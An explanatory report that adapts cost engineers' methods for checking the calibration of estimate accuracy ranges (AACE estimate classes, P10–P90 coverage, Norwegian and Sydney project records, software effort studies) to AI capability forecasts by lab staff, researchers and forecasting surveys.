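# Are the confidence ranges in AI capability forecasts calibrated? A test borrowed from cost estimating

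## What an accuracy range claims, in cost estimating and in AI forecasting

An accuracy range consists of a low and a high limit around an estimate, and the probability that the outcome will fall between them. Cost engineers, who predict what refineries, power lines and buildings will cost, routinely state such ranges. For a chemical plant, they might give an estimate of $100 million with a range of −15% to +25% at 80% confidence. After a plant is built, its final cost is known, and with records from enough plants, anyone can count how many final costs fell inside their ranges.

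Employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, academic researchers and professional forecasters also state ranges when they forecast what AI will be able to do. They give ranges for the score that AI systems will reach on a test, or for the date when a system will first manage some task. Anyone who plans around these forecasts needs to know whether an 80% range contains the outcome about 80% of the time or only half the time.

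### From a base estimate to a range

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Cost Engineering Terminology* (2024), the glossary of AACE International, the cost engineers' professional association. The glossary defines a cost estimate as a prediction of a project's probable costs for a documented scope, a defined location and a point in time. Scope means exactly what the owner intends to build, and on what assumptions.

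The estimator starts with a base estimate, which leaves out general price rises, currency movements and any allowance for risk. The estimator then adds contingency, which is money for things that nobody can yet itemise but that experience shows will together add cost, such as omissions in the estimate or unfinished design details. Contingency usually does not cover major changes of scope or extraordinary events such as natural disasters. When the owner sets contingency at the 50% level, AACE International expects even a well-run project to spend it.

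How much to add depends on a risk analysis, which produces a distribution of possible final costs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls the cumulative form of this distribution an S curve. For each possible cost, the curve shows the probability that the project will cost that much or less. Three commonly used points on the curve are P10, P50 and P90, the costs that the project has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of not exceeding. The range from P10 to P90 therefore holds 80% of the probability, with 10% on each side.

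Suppose a plant has a base estimate of $90 million, and the risk analysis puts P10 at $85 million, P50 at $100 million and P90 at $125 million. If the owner funds the project at P50, the contingency is $10 million, the estimate including contingency is $100 million, and the 80% range around it runs from −15% to +25%. A more cautious owner might fund the project at P70. John Hollmann, a cost engineer who contributed to several of AACE's guidelines, writes in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that managements commonly choose a level between P50 and P70. The choice changes the budget but not the distribution, because setting money aside does not make the cost of the plant more certain.

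### Why a range needs its confidence level

The confidence level of a range is the share of outcomes that should fall inside ranges of that kind. Cost engineers also use the phrase for a single figure, so that P50 has a confidence level of 50%. "80% confidence" in a cost report can therefore refer to either a range or the single figure P80. AACE calls the two-sided share a "confidence interval", and GAO notes that statisticians use "confidence level" in a different sense from cost engineers.

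Nobody can test a range that has no stated confidence level. Suppose an estimator gives a range of −15% to +25% for each of a long series of projects, without a confidence level, and seven in ten final costs fall inside the range. The ranges were too wide if the estimator meant 50% confidence, too narrow if 90%, and about right if 70%, and the estimator can say afterwards that they meant 70%.

Hollmann calls a range incomplete until the estimator has stated the confidence in it. Hollmann also asks for the reference point, because the percentages may surround either the base estimate or the funded amount, which includes contingency. For the invented plant, −15% to +25% around the funded $100 million gives $85 million to $125 million. The same percentages around the base estimate of $90 million give $76.5 million to $112.5 million. A final cost of $118 million is therefore a hit, meaning an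 outcome inside the range, if the reference point is the funded amount, but a miss if it is the base estimate.

When AACE International announced its guideline on how to state ranges, *Communicating Expected Estimate Accuracy* (2021), it complained that plus and minus percentages too often come without the other information a reader needs to judge them.

### The five estimate classes

The right width for a range depends a good deal on how much the estimator knew about the project. AACE sorts estimates into five classes, from Class 5 (least defined) to Class 1 (most defined), based solely on the maturity of the documents that define the project. For a Class 5 estimate, the estimator may know little more than the plant's type, location and capacity, and may need less than an hour to prepare it. By Class 3, the usual basis for a request for full funding, engineers have drawn up the piping and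 instrumentation diagrams and a nearly complete list of equipment.

*Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011) gives these typical limits for the process industries, which make chemicals, petrochemicals and refined hydrocarbons.

| Class | Share of project definition complete | Typical use | Low limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% to 2% | Screening of concepts | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
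| 4 | 1% to 15% | Feasibility study | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | Budget authorisation | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30% to 75% | Cost control, bid or tender | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| 1 | 65% to 100% | Check estimate, bid or tender | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

The percentages apply to the estimate after contingency is added, typically at P50, and assume that the scope doesn't change. The range between the low and high limits typically represents about 80% confidence. Anyone quoting the bands today should check them against a later edition, AACE International's *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020).

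The scope of a project planned decades ahead is almost certain to change before anyone builds it. If nobody plans to update its cost estimate as scope and technology change, AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) recommends leaving the estimate unclassified or labelling it "Class 10", and gives no accuracy range for it.

### A class band is not a project's range

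Each limit in the table is a range of values. A Class 5 estimate of $100 million might have a range as narrow as $80 million to $130 million or as broad as $50 million to $200 million, and the class alone does not determine which. People use the term accuracy range both for this typical band and for the range that a risk analysis gives for one project, such as the $85 million to $125 million above, but only the second is a claim about that project.

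AACE has tried for decades to keep the two apart. Its first guideline, in 1958, described four types of estimate with fixed accuracy ranges. In 1997 it replaced these with the five classes and a "range-of-ranges", because accuracy depends on more than how well the scope is defined. A plant with new technology is much harder to price than a copy of an existing one, so a Class 5 estimate for a repeat plant with good cost records can be as accurate as a Class 3 estimate for a novel process. Ranges also vary by industry. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Bredehoeft, 2012) puts the widest typical Class 5 range for ordinary buildings at −30% to +50%, about half the width of the one for process plants. The 2022 guide warns against using the ranges as absolute measures or targets. On complex projects, or where the owner manages projects badly, the true high limit may be more than twice the printed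 one.

The warning has had limited effect. Hollmann writes that many people misquote AACE as the source of specific ranges, and that this belief in standard figures often ends discussion of a project's risks. Western Power's *AACE International Recommended Estimate Classification System*, a one-page chart from an Australian electricity network, gives a band for each class under a heading that mentions an 80% confidence interval. It does not mention risk analysis, so busy readers could mistake the band for their own project's range.

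This confusion would invalidate a calibration test. Suppose a Class 4 project finishes 40% over its estimate. The printed high limit for Class 4 is anything from +20% to +50%, so the result is a miss if the limit is +20% but a hit if it is +50%. With a project-specific range of −20% to +35%, the result is clearly a miss.

### Coverage, calibration and informativeness

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant builds ten similar ones, each with an estimate of $100 million and an 80% range of $85 million to $125 million. About eight of the ten final costs should fall inside the range. Coverage is the share that do, so eight in ten is 80% coverage. Ranges are calibrated if their coverage matches the stated confidence level over many estimates. Chance will often produce seven or nine hits instead of eight, and a single plant that finishes at $130 million doesn't show that the range was wrong,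 because an 80% range allows for one miss in five. If P10 and P90 are right, about one plant in ten should finish below $85 million and one in ten above $125 million. Two misses that are both overruns hint at optimism, but two are far too few to establish it.

Good coverage is not enough to make a range useful. If an estimator gave every plant a range of $20 million to $500 million, all ten costs would fall inside, but the ranges would be too wide for setting a budget. Ranges must also be informative, which depends on how narrow they are and whether they are wider where the uncertainty is greater. The second part is easy to overlook. Suppose five of the ten plants are copies of an existing design, five use a new process, and the estimator gives all ten the same range. The costs of all five copies and three of the new-process plants fall inside it. Coverage is 80%, but the range was too wide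 for the copies and too narrow for the new process.

Statisticians draw the same distinction and call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), following work by Gneiting and colleagues, describes the forecaster's aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. AACE's glossary uses "calibration" slightly differently, to mean adjusting a model or an expert's probabilities so that they fit observed results better.

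### The two forms of AI forecast

An AI capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do. It usually takes one of two forms.

In one kind of AI forecast, the forecaster fixes a date and predicts a score, usually on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A forecaster might say, with 80% confidence, that the best score on a certain mathematics benchmark at the end of 2027 will be between 60% and 85%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of this kind, in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Whether 20 points is a bad error depends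 on how wide a range the forecasters would have put around their figure, which we can't work out from the median.

In the other form, the forecaster fixes an achievement and predicts its date, for instance that a system will first pass a given test between 2027 and 2032. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) collected dates from AI experts for a list of milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, added ranges, each running from the date by which a milestone had a 25% chance of having happened to the date by which it had a 75% chance. These are 50% ranges, so if they are calibrated, about half of the milestones should happen inside them.

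Forecasts of scores and forecasts of dates can both be described in cost engineers' terms. In a score forecast, the benchmark and the date are part of the scope, and the score corresponds to the final cost. A forecast date is like a project's completion date, and AACE's guideline on stating accuracy applies to durations as well as costs. A score forecast can be checked on a known day, but a date forecast can remain unresolved for decades.

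Some published figures only look like ranges. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. These percentages show how far the respondents disagreed with one another, not how unsure each of them was, so the two dates are not a P50 and a P90.

### Whether the check carries over

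The cost engineers' check might show whether forecasts like these are calibrated, and parts of it already appear in the AI literature. Experts in the 2017 survey expected many of its milestones within ten years, and the paper noted that the outcomes would provide evidence about individual experts' reliability. Those ten years are now almost over. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) included calibration questions in an expert survey, but not all of them had answers yet, so as a stopgap the analysis singled out the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of 0% or 100% on at least one of these questions. This identifies experts who claimed certainty about the future, which is a much cruder test than measuring coverage.

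The closest precedent is *Forecasting AI Progress*, which compared the number of milestones reached with the number the forecasts implied. This tests the forecasts against outcomes, but it can miss errors that cancel. A survey that puts some milestones far too early and others far too late may get the total right while most of its ranges fail.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. That is a fair criticism of the forecasts the review covers, which concern when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. It is less true of forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead, as the 2025 survey shows.

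None of these works takes its method from cost engineering, and nobody seems to have proposed doing so in print. The comparison is this report's own. Statisticians can test coverage without cost engineering. This report borrows from it only because cost engineers tie each range to a documented scope and do not count a change of scope against the range, and AI forecasts often face the same problem of changing scope. Christensen and Dysert exclude software development and research work from their classes, so forecasters cannot use AACE bands to decide how wide a range for an AI benchmark should be.

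## Checking cost ranges against final costs

To check an organisation's 80% ranges, a tester needs a set of finished projects and the ranges the estimators wrote down before work began. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the effort goes into deciding which estimate to test and making the final cost comparable with it.

### The steps in order

The tester first chooses which estimate to check, because a large project has several. The invented plant from the previous section might have had an estimate of $60 million when it was only an idea, $80 million after a feasibility study and $100 million when the owner approved it. A final cost of $118 million is 97% above the first figure but only 18% above the last. Testers usually use the estimate from the investment decision, when the owner commits the money. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl report in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013)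 that they could typically identify this point, even though planning differs between countries and types of project.

Testing the range stated at the investment decision leaves out earlier changes in the estimate. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold (2025), in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a report on early cost control in Norwegian government projects, note that estimates have often risen by tens of per cent during planning, before that decision. A range stated at the decision can be well calibrated even if the first published figure was far too low. The tester should therefore choose the stage in advance and use the same one for every project.

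Next the tester records the low limit, the high limit, the confidence level and the reference point, as the estimator stated them before anyone knew the outcome. Many organisations lack usable records. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, examined more than 100 software projects at six organisations. About 30% of the projects had minimum and maximum hours estimated for each activity, but only three had logged the actual hours under the same headings as the estimate.

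The next step is to wait for the final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that a large project can take five, ten or more budget years from the decision to build until it opens, and that owners sometimes withhold the final cost because an overrun embarrasses them. They had figures for 343 projects but dropped 27 because they could not establish whether the data were valid. Such gaps probably make the record look better than it is. Counting too early has a similar effect, because projects in trouble tend to finish late and the first to finish are likely to be the ones that went well.

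The tester first normalises the final cost by restating it in the prices of the estimate and for the same scope. Say the invented plant cost $126 million, but construction prices rose by 8% after the estimate. In the estimate's prices it cost about $117 million, which is inside the range of $85 million to $125 million. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* lists price rises, design changes and growth in scope as three explanations that recur in reviews of large projects. Price rises can have a very large effect. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), an analysis of 245 dams, calculates that planners would have to add 99% to their estimates at constant prices to bring the risk of an overrun down to 20%, or 176% if the figure also has to cover unexpected inflation.

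The tester then counts the hits, including any final cost exactly on a limit, and calculates the coverage, leaving out projects that had no range. The tester also records whether each miss was above or below the range. If nearly all the misses are overruns, the estimators probably set the ranges too low. Too many misses on both sides suggest that the ranges were too narrow. Finally, the tester checks whether the projects with wider ranges also had larger errors.

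### A small count from start to finish

*The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating* (Napier and Liu, 2008) includes enough figures for readers to repeat the count. It covers 11 water projects in the Sydney region, worth between A$4 million and A$120 million. One team had estimated all of them in workshops with the client, the engineers and other people who knew the job. The participants gave a favourable, a likely and an unfavourable figure for each cost item. They also listed problems that might arise, with a probability and a cost for each. A computer then simulated the project, usually 5,000 times, randomly selecting a value for each item and which problems occurred. The spread of the simulated totals gave P10 and P90.

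The table lists the ten projects for which the paper gives a range. Amounts are in millions of Australian dollars, and the last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Project | P10 | P90 | Adjusted final cost | Result | Width of range, as a share of its midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115.0 | 120.5 | 117.9 | Hit | 5% |
| B | 45.0 | 46.1 | 45.5 | Hit | 2% |
| C | 53.4 | 55.7 | 54.8 | Hit | 4% |
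| D | 4.54 | 4.9 | 4.56 | Hit | 8% |
| E | 14.19 | 15.07 | 14.72 | Hit | 6% |
| G | 28.6 | 32.2 | 31.3 | Hit | 12% |
| H | 49.58 | 58.9 | 56.0 | Hit | 17% |
| I | 29.2 | 32.6 | 27.0 | Miss, low | 11% |
| J | 43.25 | 50.3 | 48.4 | Hit | 15% |
| K | 51.0 | 65.0 | 58.3 | Hit | 24% |

Napier and Liu report that 10 of the 11 final costs fell between P10 and P90, but their figures support only 9 of 10. The eleventh project, F, has no range because they could not obtain its risk model, so its final cost, 4% over the estimate, cannot count as a hit. Nine out of ten is still a good result for 80% ranges, and the one miss was an underrun.

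The good result is partly due to how they prepared the data. They left out projects with many significant scope changes. They also subtracted from the final costs any extra spending caused by risks the model had omitted, usually because these had seemed very unlikely. That second adjustment is hard to defend in a test of coverage. Each unlikely event may be too improbable to list, but a large project is exposed to many of them, and a P90 should allow for the few that happen. The range for project B was only A$1.1 million wide on a job of A$45 million, so even a modest subtraction could have determined whether the final cost fell within it.

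Wider ranges did at least go with larger errors, though with ten projects this could easily be luck. Projects A to E were alliances, in which the client and the contractor share the risks and work to one target cost. Their ranges were narrow, and four of the five final costs were within 1% of the midpoint. Projects G to K were design-and-construct contracts, in which the contractor bears only the risks of the work in the contract and the client pays for any changes. Their ranges were wider, and four of the five final costs were at least 3% away from the midpoint.

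### Norway's large government projects

Norway has the best direct test. Since 2000 its government has required outside consultants to review the cost estimates of large public investments before parliament approves the funding. The Ministry of Finance hires the consultants and funds the Concept Research Programme, a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that follows the projects.

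Jørgensen, Welde and Halkjelsvik (2021), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates*, examined 69 of these projects. They argue that a tester must first know what kind of figure an estimate is. If it is a P50, about half of the final costs should exceed it. The average overrun is the wrong test, because a few very expensive projects can pull it well above zero even when every P50 was right. It is also the wrong test for a P85, since most projects should cost less than that estimate.

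On this basis, the P50 figures were quite accurate, with no bias towards costs that were too low or too high, and the ranges were reasonably well calibrated. But projects with wider ranges did not turn out to be more uncertain, so nobody could have used the widths to identify the projects most likely to stray from their estimates.

*Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) describes a test of whether estimators give wider ranges to riskier projects. Each range is divided by its midpoint, so that large and small projects are comparable, and this relative width is then correlated with the size of the estimating error. A correlation near zero or below means that the estimators could not tell risky work from safe work. Even perfect ranges would not give a very high correlation, because a risky project sometimes finishes close to its estimate by luck.

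Uninformative widths may do little harm if a finance ministry only wants to know how much to hold in reserve for all its projects together. But if it has to treat projects differently, it will reserve too much money for safe projects and too little for risky ones, and it can't use the ranges to decide which projects to supervise more closely. It could give every project the same percentage range, taken from past errors, and lose very little. Jørgensen gives the example of a company where 90% of past software projects took less than 1,000 hours. An estimator there can give 1,000 hours as the P90 for every new project and be perfectly calibrated without having looked at any of them.

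Line-item ranging, a common method of risk analysis, produces almost the same range every time. The estimator puts a low and a high figure on each item in the cost estimate, and a computer simulates the total without modelling the risks that would affect many items at once. Errors in separate items then largely cancel. If an estimate has 100 equal items, each uncertain by 30% and independent of the others, the uncertainty of the total is only 3%. Hollmann cites research by the consultancy IPA in which this method gave a contingency of about 9%, give or take 4 percentage points, whatever the project's actual risks. The method may not explain the Norwegian result, since Norway's estimators may have worked quite differently.

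A second Norwegian record covers more projects but tests only the upper limit. When parliament funds a project, it approves a cost frame, a ceiling that lies near P85, so about 85% of projects should finish within it. In early results of the review scheme, 80% did. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about 25% of 96 projects had overrun. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that three in four of 111 projects cost less than the budget parliament set, and that the average project finished 5% below its budget.

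These results are good by international standards, as the researchers say, but they fall a little short of the stated probability. If every budget in the 2024 study stood at P85, about 17 of the 111 projects should have overrun, but the actual number was closer to 28. The average underrun of 5% doesn't show that the budgets were cautious, because a budget at P85 should exceed the typical final cost. The three counts are not independent evidence, since they come from the same scheme and must share many projects. The latest count may also make the scheme look better than it is, because it leaves out some large projects that are still under construction and, according to the study, already have trouble with costs and schedules.

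The research programme's 2025 report covers the years before the investment decision. In 2017 the ministry began to require a formal cost target for this phase and a log of every change to a project's content or cost. Welde and colleagues studied 20 road, rail, building and computing projects under the new rules, and found that estimates at the end of the phase were on average 3% above the target. They think the increases would probably have been much larger without the rules. The logs could be useful to anyone who later normalises these projects' costs, but many entries lack a date, a cost or the name of the decision-maker.

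### Ranges that held too few outcomes

Software estimates have done much worse. They also resemble AI forecasts more than the Norwegian estimates do, because people usually set the limits by judgement, without a risk model.

Jørgensen and colleagues analysed 49 activities from the three industrial projects with usable records. For each activity, developers had estimated a minimum and maximum number of hours, with a result outside that range meant to be very unlikely. The ranges contained 33%, 44% and 21% of the outcomes in the three projects. "Very unlikely" was not defined as a percentage, so these figures can't be compared with an exact confidence level, but 21% is too low under any sensible reading. In 13 student projects, the instructions did specify 90%, and average coverage was 62%. The gap was larger in an earlier experiment they cite, where student programmers' 98% ranges contained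 only 60% of the outcomes, rising to about 70% after training.

In the industrial projects too, the width of a range did not indicate whether it would contain the activity's final cost. The ranges that contained it had a median width of 0.51 times the estimate, and those that missed it had a median width of 0.54 times the estimate. One of the projects would have needed ranges nearly nine times as wide for 90% of them to contain the final cost, and its managers would probably not have accepted ranges that wide.

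Part of the trouble seems to be that people don't use the confidence level when they set the limits. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students to estimate the same programming task, with one group giving a 50% range and three others giving 75%, 90% and 99% ranges. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the first group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If 0.8 was right for the 50% range, a normal distribution would make the 90% range about 2.0 times the estimate and the 99% range about 3.1 times. The students might have distinguished between confidence levels if the researchers had asked each of them for several ranges, but in practice people usually request only one.

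In a later analysis, fourteen professional developers gave 90% ranges for 30 maintenance tasks that a telecom company had already completed, and learned the true figure after each one. They were overconfident despite this immediate feedback. Jørgensen reports that they fell short of 90% by 24 points on average, which means that about 66% of their ranges contained the true figure. The best developer reached 87%, and the worst, whose ranges were far narrower than anyone else's, reached only 10%.

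The evidence for large industrial plants is less direct. Hollmann describes the final costs of large process-industry projects, excluding major scope changes and general price rises. The middle 80% came in between about 10% below the approved budget and 70% above it, and the median project overran by 21%. Engineers commonly quote a range of ±10% at approval. That range would have held fewer than 40% of these projects, since a tenth came in more than 10% below budget and half overran by more than 21%. The budgets already included contingency, typically 5% to 10%, but an even chance of staying within budget would have required about 31%.

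Hollmann (2012), in *Estimate Accuracy*, compares more than 50 years of such research with what managers expect, and accuses many cost engineers of going along with managers' biases by using unreliable methods of risk analysis. Evidence from outside the process industries supports this complaint. Hollmann, Bali and colleagues (2014) collected estimates and final costs for 24 Canadian hydropower projects that were completed between 1974 and 2014 and cost from C$50 million to C$3.6 billion. AACE's published ranges for hydropower were too narrow, and actual costs were also much higher than those ranges implied because owners had set contingency too low. Hollmann, Almeida and colleagues (2017) applied the same approach to overhead power lines in Canada.

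These comparisons test AACE's typical bands, so they show only that an estimator who copied a band from the table would often have been wrong. An estimator who did a proper risk analysis for one of the 24 dams and power stations might have stated a much wider range and been right.

### Why overruns are not coverage

Most of the literature on cost accuracy reports only how far final costs exceeded estimates. *Should we build more large dams?* gives a median overrun of 26% and an average of 96%, which is so much higher because a few projects had very large overruns. For rail projects it gives a median of 40%, and a fifth of them overran by more than 57%. These figures don't measure the coverage of anyone's ranges, because they compare final costs with single-figure estimates. If the planners of a railway had stated an 80% range from 10% below their estimate to 80% above it, an overrun of 57%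 would have fallen inside the range.

*A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) covers research on cost errors in US weapons programmes, public works and new kinds of energy plant. It found that the errors depended mainly on how well the planners had defined the system, how much it changed afterwards and how new the technology was. This helps to explain which projects need wide ranges, but it doesn't show whether the Department of Defense's ranges, where it stated any, were wide enough.

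Cost overruns can fall without calibration improving. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found that Norway's outside reviews had reduced overruns, but that the public authorities' own estimates had become no more accurate, because the authorities had begun to overestimate systematically. Hollmann reports that small projects run by individual plants also tend to finish slightly under budget, because managers pad the estimates to avoid spending weeks arguing for more money. Both cases would look like successes in a study of overruns alone, but a test of the P50 estimates would show that the estimates were too high.

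Data on overruns are still useful for making new ranges. An estimator who knows how far the final costs of similar projects were from their estimates can apply the same spread to the next estimate, and a tester can check the resulting range against the final cost once that project finishes.

### What the better ranges had in common

Outside review is the most obvious difference between the Norwegian estimates and the rest. Welde and Klakegg credit it, together with probabilistic estimating, for the low rate of overruns. Odeck and colleagues offer more specific evidence for outside review, finding that the consultants' estimates were more accurate than those of the authorities whose projects they reviewed. However, the government introduced both practices nationwide, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The ministry in charge of the scheme also funds the programme that produced most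 of this research, although the programme has published unflattering findings too, including that the ranges were uninformative.

A reviewer may help mainly because they risk less by giving a wide or high range. A software developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would take a very wide range as a sign of incompetence, and that it was better to miss more often than to give a meaningless range. In the process industries, Hollmann writes, an estimator whose high figure stops a project may damage their career. The developer and the estimator both have a reason to state narrow or low ranges, even if they privately believe otherwise.

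The way the question is asked also matters. The fourteen developers with 66% coverage were half of a group of 28, which the researchers had divided at random. Instead of limits, the other half gave their most likely figure and then the probability that the true figure would lie between half and twice that estimate. Jørgensen found that the average gap between stated confidence and results was 2 points in this half, compared with 24 in the first. However, the 90% ranges he derived from their answers were about a quarter wider, and they were just as poor at separating risky tasks from safe ones.

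The Sydney workshops dealt with the same weakness differently. Their usual model treated a participant's best and worst figures as P10 and P90, not as absolute limits, on the grounds that few people have experienced the most extreme cases. The simulation could then produce values more extreme than any the participants had suggested.

Past data should help too. In *Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2008) recommends finding 10 to 20 earlier projects that were about as hard to estimate, listing how far each one's actual effort was from its estimate, and using those errors to set the range for the new project. One experiment suggests why this might work. Jørgensen and colleagues gave 20 professionals the specification of a finished project that had taken about 2,400 hours, and only two of their 90% ranges contained that figure. Both came from managers who dealt with customers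 and contracts, one of whom had set the range at 50% below and above the estimate. None of the developers or technical project managers succeeded, perhaps because they built up their estimates from detailed lists of tasks and left some out. But all 20 professionals estimated the same project, so the experiment tested their ranges against only one outcome.

There is less direct evidence for using past data than the advice to use it suggests. *Reference class forecasting*, which Flyvbjerg proposed for public works, adjusts a new estimate using the overruns of comparable projects. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, a study of an Australian road authority, notes that few people have tested how accurate the results are. For software, Jørgensen and colleagues say that ranges from formal models seem to be more accurate than those from human judgement, but that they sometimes achieve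 this by being too wide to be useful.

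## Finding AI forecasts that state a range that can be checked

By the time an owner approves a new plant, the cost estimate has a date, a documented scope and often a range. People often forecast AI capabilities in interviews, essays and social media posts, and many leave out how confident they are or what would prove them wrong. A tester first has to pick out the forecasts that can be checked, and few of those made by AI company staff can be.

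### Five entry conditions

A forecast can go into a test of coverage if it has all of the following:

1. a dated record of the exact words
2. a named quantity or event
3. a stated probability, or a range with a confidence level
4. a deadline
5. a rule for resolution, which settles who will decide the outcome and on what evidence

In one much-discussed example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Testers need the dated transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), because people misremember forecasts. Fortune (2026), for instance, gave the period as six to nine months, which would move the final deadline from September to December 2025.

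The statement also has a usable deadline, 10 September 2025, but it fails the other three conditions. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, or whether to count every line that AI produces or only the lines that programmers keep. He said "I think" instead of giving a probability, and nobody had agreed how to decide the outcome. A version that met all five conditions might have been: "I am 80% confident that AI will write between 50% and 95% of the lines added to Anthropic's own software in August 2025, as counted by an outside auditor."

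The forecasting site Metaculus (2025) has a question with a better rule. It asks forecasters to predict the date when Anthropic will first report that an AI system has reached certain levels of risk from automated AI research. The question opened in July 2025 and closes in 2041. Only two people have answered it, so their dates mean little, but a tester could score the forecasts by reading Anthropic's reports, without judging any AI system. However, the outcome depends on the company's own announcement, and Anthropic has revised its list of risk thresholds before, for example in March 2025.

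A forecast without a probability or a range can still reveal bias. If any other part is missing, two honest testers could score the same forecast differently. Testers shouldn't fill the gap after they have seen the outcome, because they could then choose the reading that gives the result they expect.

### Ranges with a confidence level

Testing coverage requires ranges with confidence levels, which lab staff very rarely state. Amodei came close in the same interview, saying with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years".

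Amodei's forecast could be a range from March 2027 to March 2029, or it could be a 70% to 80% chance that such models will exist by March 2029, with no lower limit. If they arrived in January 2027, the forecast would be wrong on the first reading but right on the second. His stated doubt was that the technology might stop improving, which suggests the second reading. That makes the forecast a single probability, and it hasn't resolved yet.

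A range can also be built from two probabilities. In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast when AI will be able to do AI research and development with no human involved. Clark (2026) put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028 and at 30% for 2027. If the 30% means "by the end of 2027", these are two points on the S curve that cost engineers use. The end of 2027 is Clark's P30 and the end of 2028 is his P60, so the year 2028 is a 30% range. Clark could have provided an 80% range by giving the dates for his P10 and P90.

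### Single probabilities

When a forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, one point on the forecaster's probability curve can be tested. A tester collects many forecasts that gave a probability of about 60% and counts how many of the events happened in time. Researchers used the same method to test Norway's cost frames. About 85% of final costs should fall within those frames.

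Clark's 60% forecast meets most of the entry conditions, but Clark defines the event in two ways, once as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" and once as a frontier model that is able to train one. A company might have a model that plausibly could do this and never let it try. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a simpler 2025 forecast from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, of "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work that people can. Without a more exact definition, people who agreed on every fact about a system could still disagree on whether it was AGI.

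Taylor's collection also includes a probability forecast whose outcome is known. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, in 2025. None did. This single failure isn't evidence of overconfidence, though it would be if McLau had made ten forecasts like this and only one had come true.

Anthropic has attached probabilities to its own capability thresholds at least twice. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, its teams estimated the chance that three more months of work on prompts and tools, with no further basic training, would push a model past certain warning levels. They gave about 30% for the level on surviving and copying itself without human help, 30% for at least one of the levels on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. These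 forecasts have a time limit, but nobody can score them because Anthropic expected to change the warning levels. At least one contributor was also forecasting results on tests that did not exist yet, while others may have meant the current ones.

The other case is a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Anthropic asked whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An employee who thought the chance was 1% therefore had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%. If Anthropic asked the same question about 20 models, the answer "under 50%" would be consistent with any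 result from none to nine of them being able to replace a researcher.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel pushed to give the reassuring answer when their employer asks again. A tester should use the original answers, for the same reason that the Sydney water projects should have kept the costs of unlisted risks in their final figures. METR also doubts that employees are calibrated on such questions, because developers in its own trials misjudged how much AI affected their work. It recommends adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

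### Point dates and values

Lab staff most often forecast a date or a value without giving a probability. Amodei's "three to six months" has two limits but no confidence level, so it belongs in this group.

Whether that forecast came true depends on whose code counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it charitably, as a forecast about Anthropic alone, and concluded about seven months later that it had not come true. Taylor also marked it false. In January 2026 Fortune called it largely true of Anthropic but put the share in most other businesses at 20% to 40%. Tom's Hardware reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and the Council on Foreign Relations put it at 80%. If the share was only about 80% in June, it was probably not 90% the previous September. Amodei was too early on most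 readings, though at Anthropic perhaps by less than the critics implied.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, did better in 2025, forecasting that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Clark reports that by early May 2026 this length had reached about 12 hours for tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. The forecast came true slightly early if that success rate is enough, but arguably not if a model must finish a day's work nearly every time.

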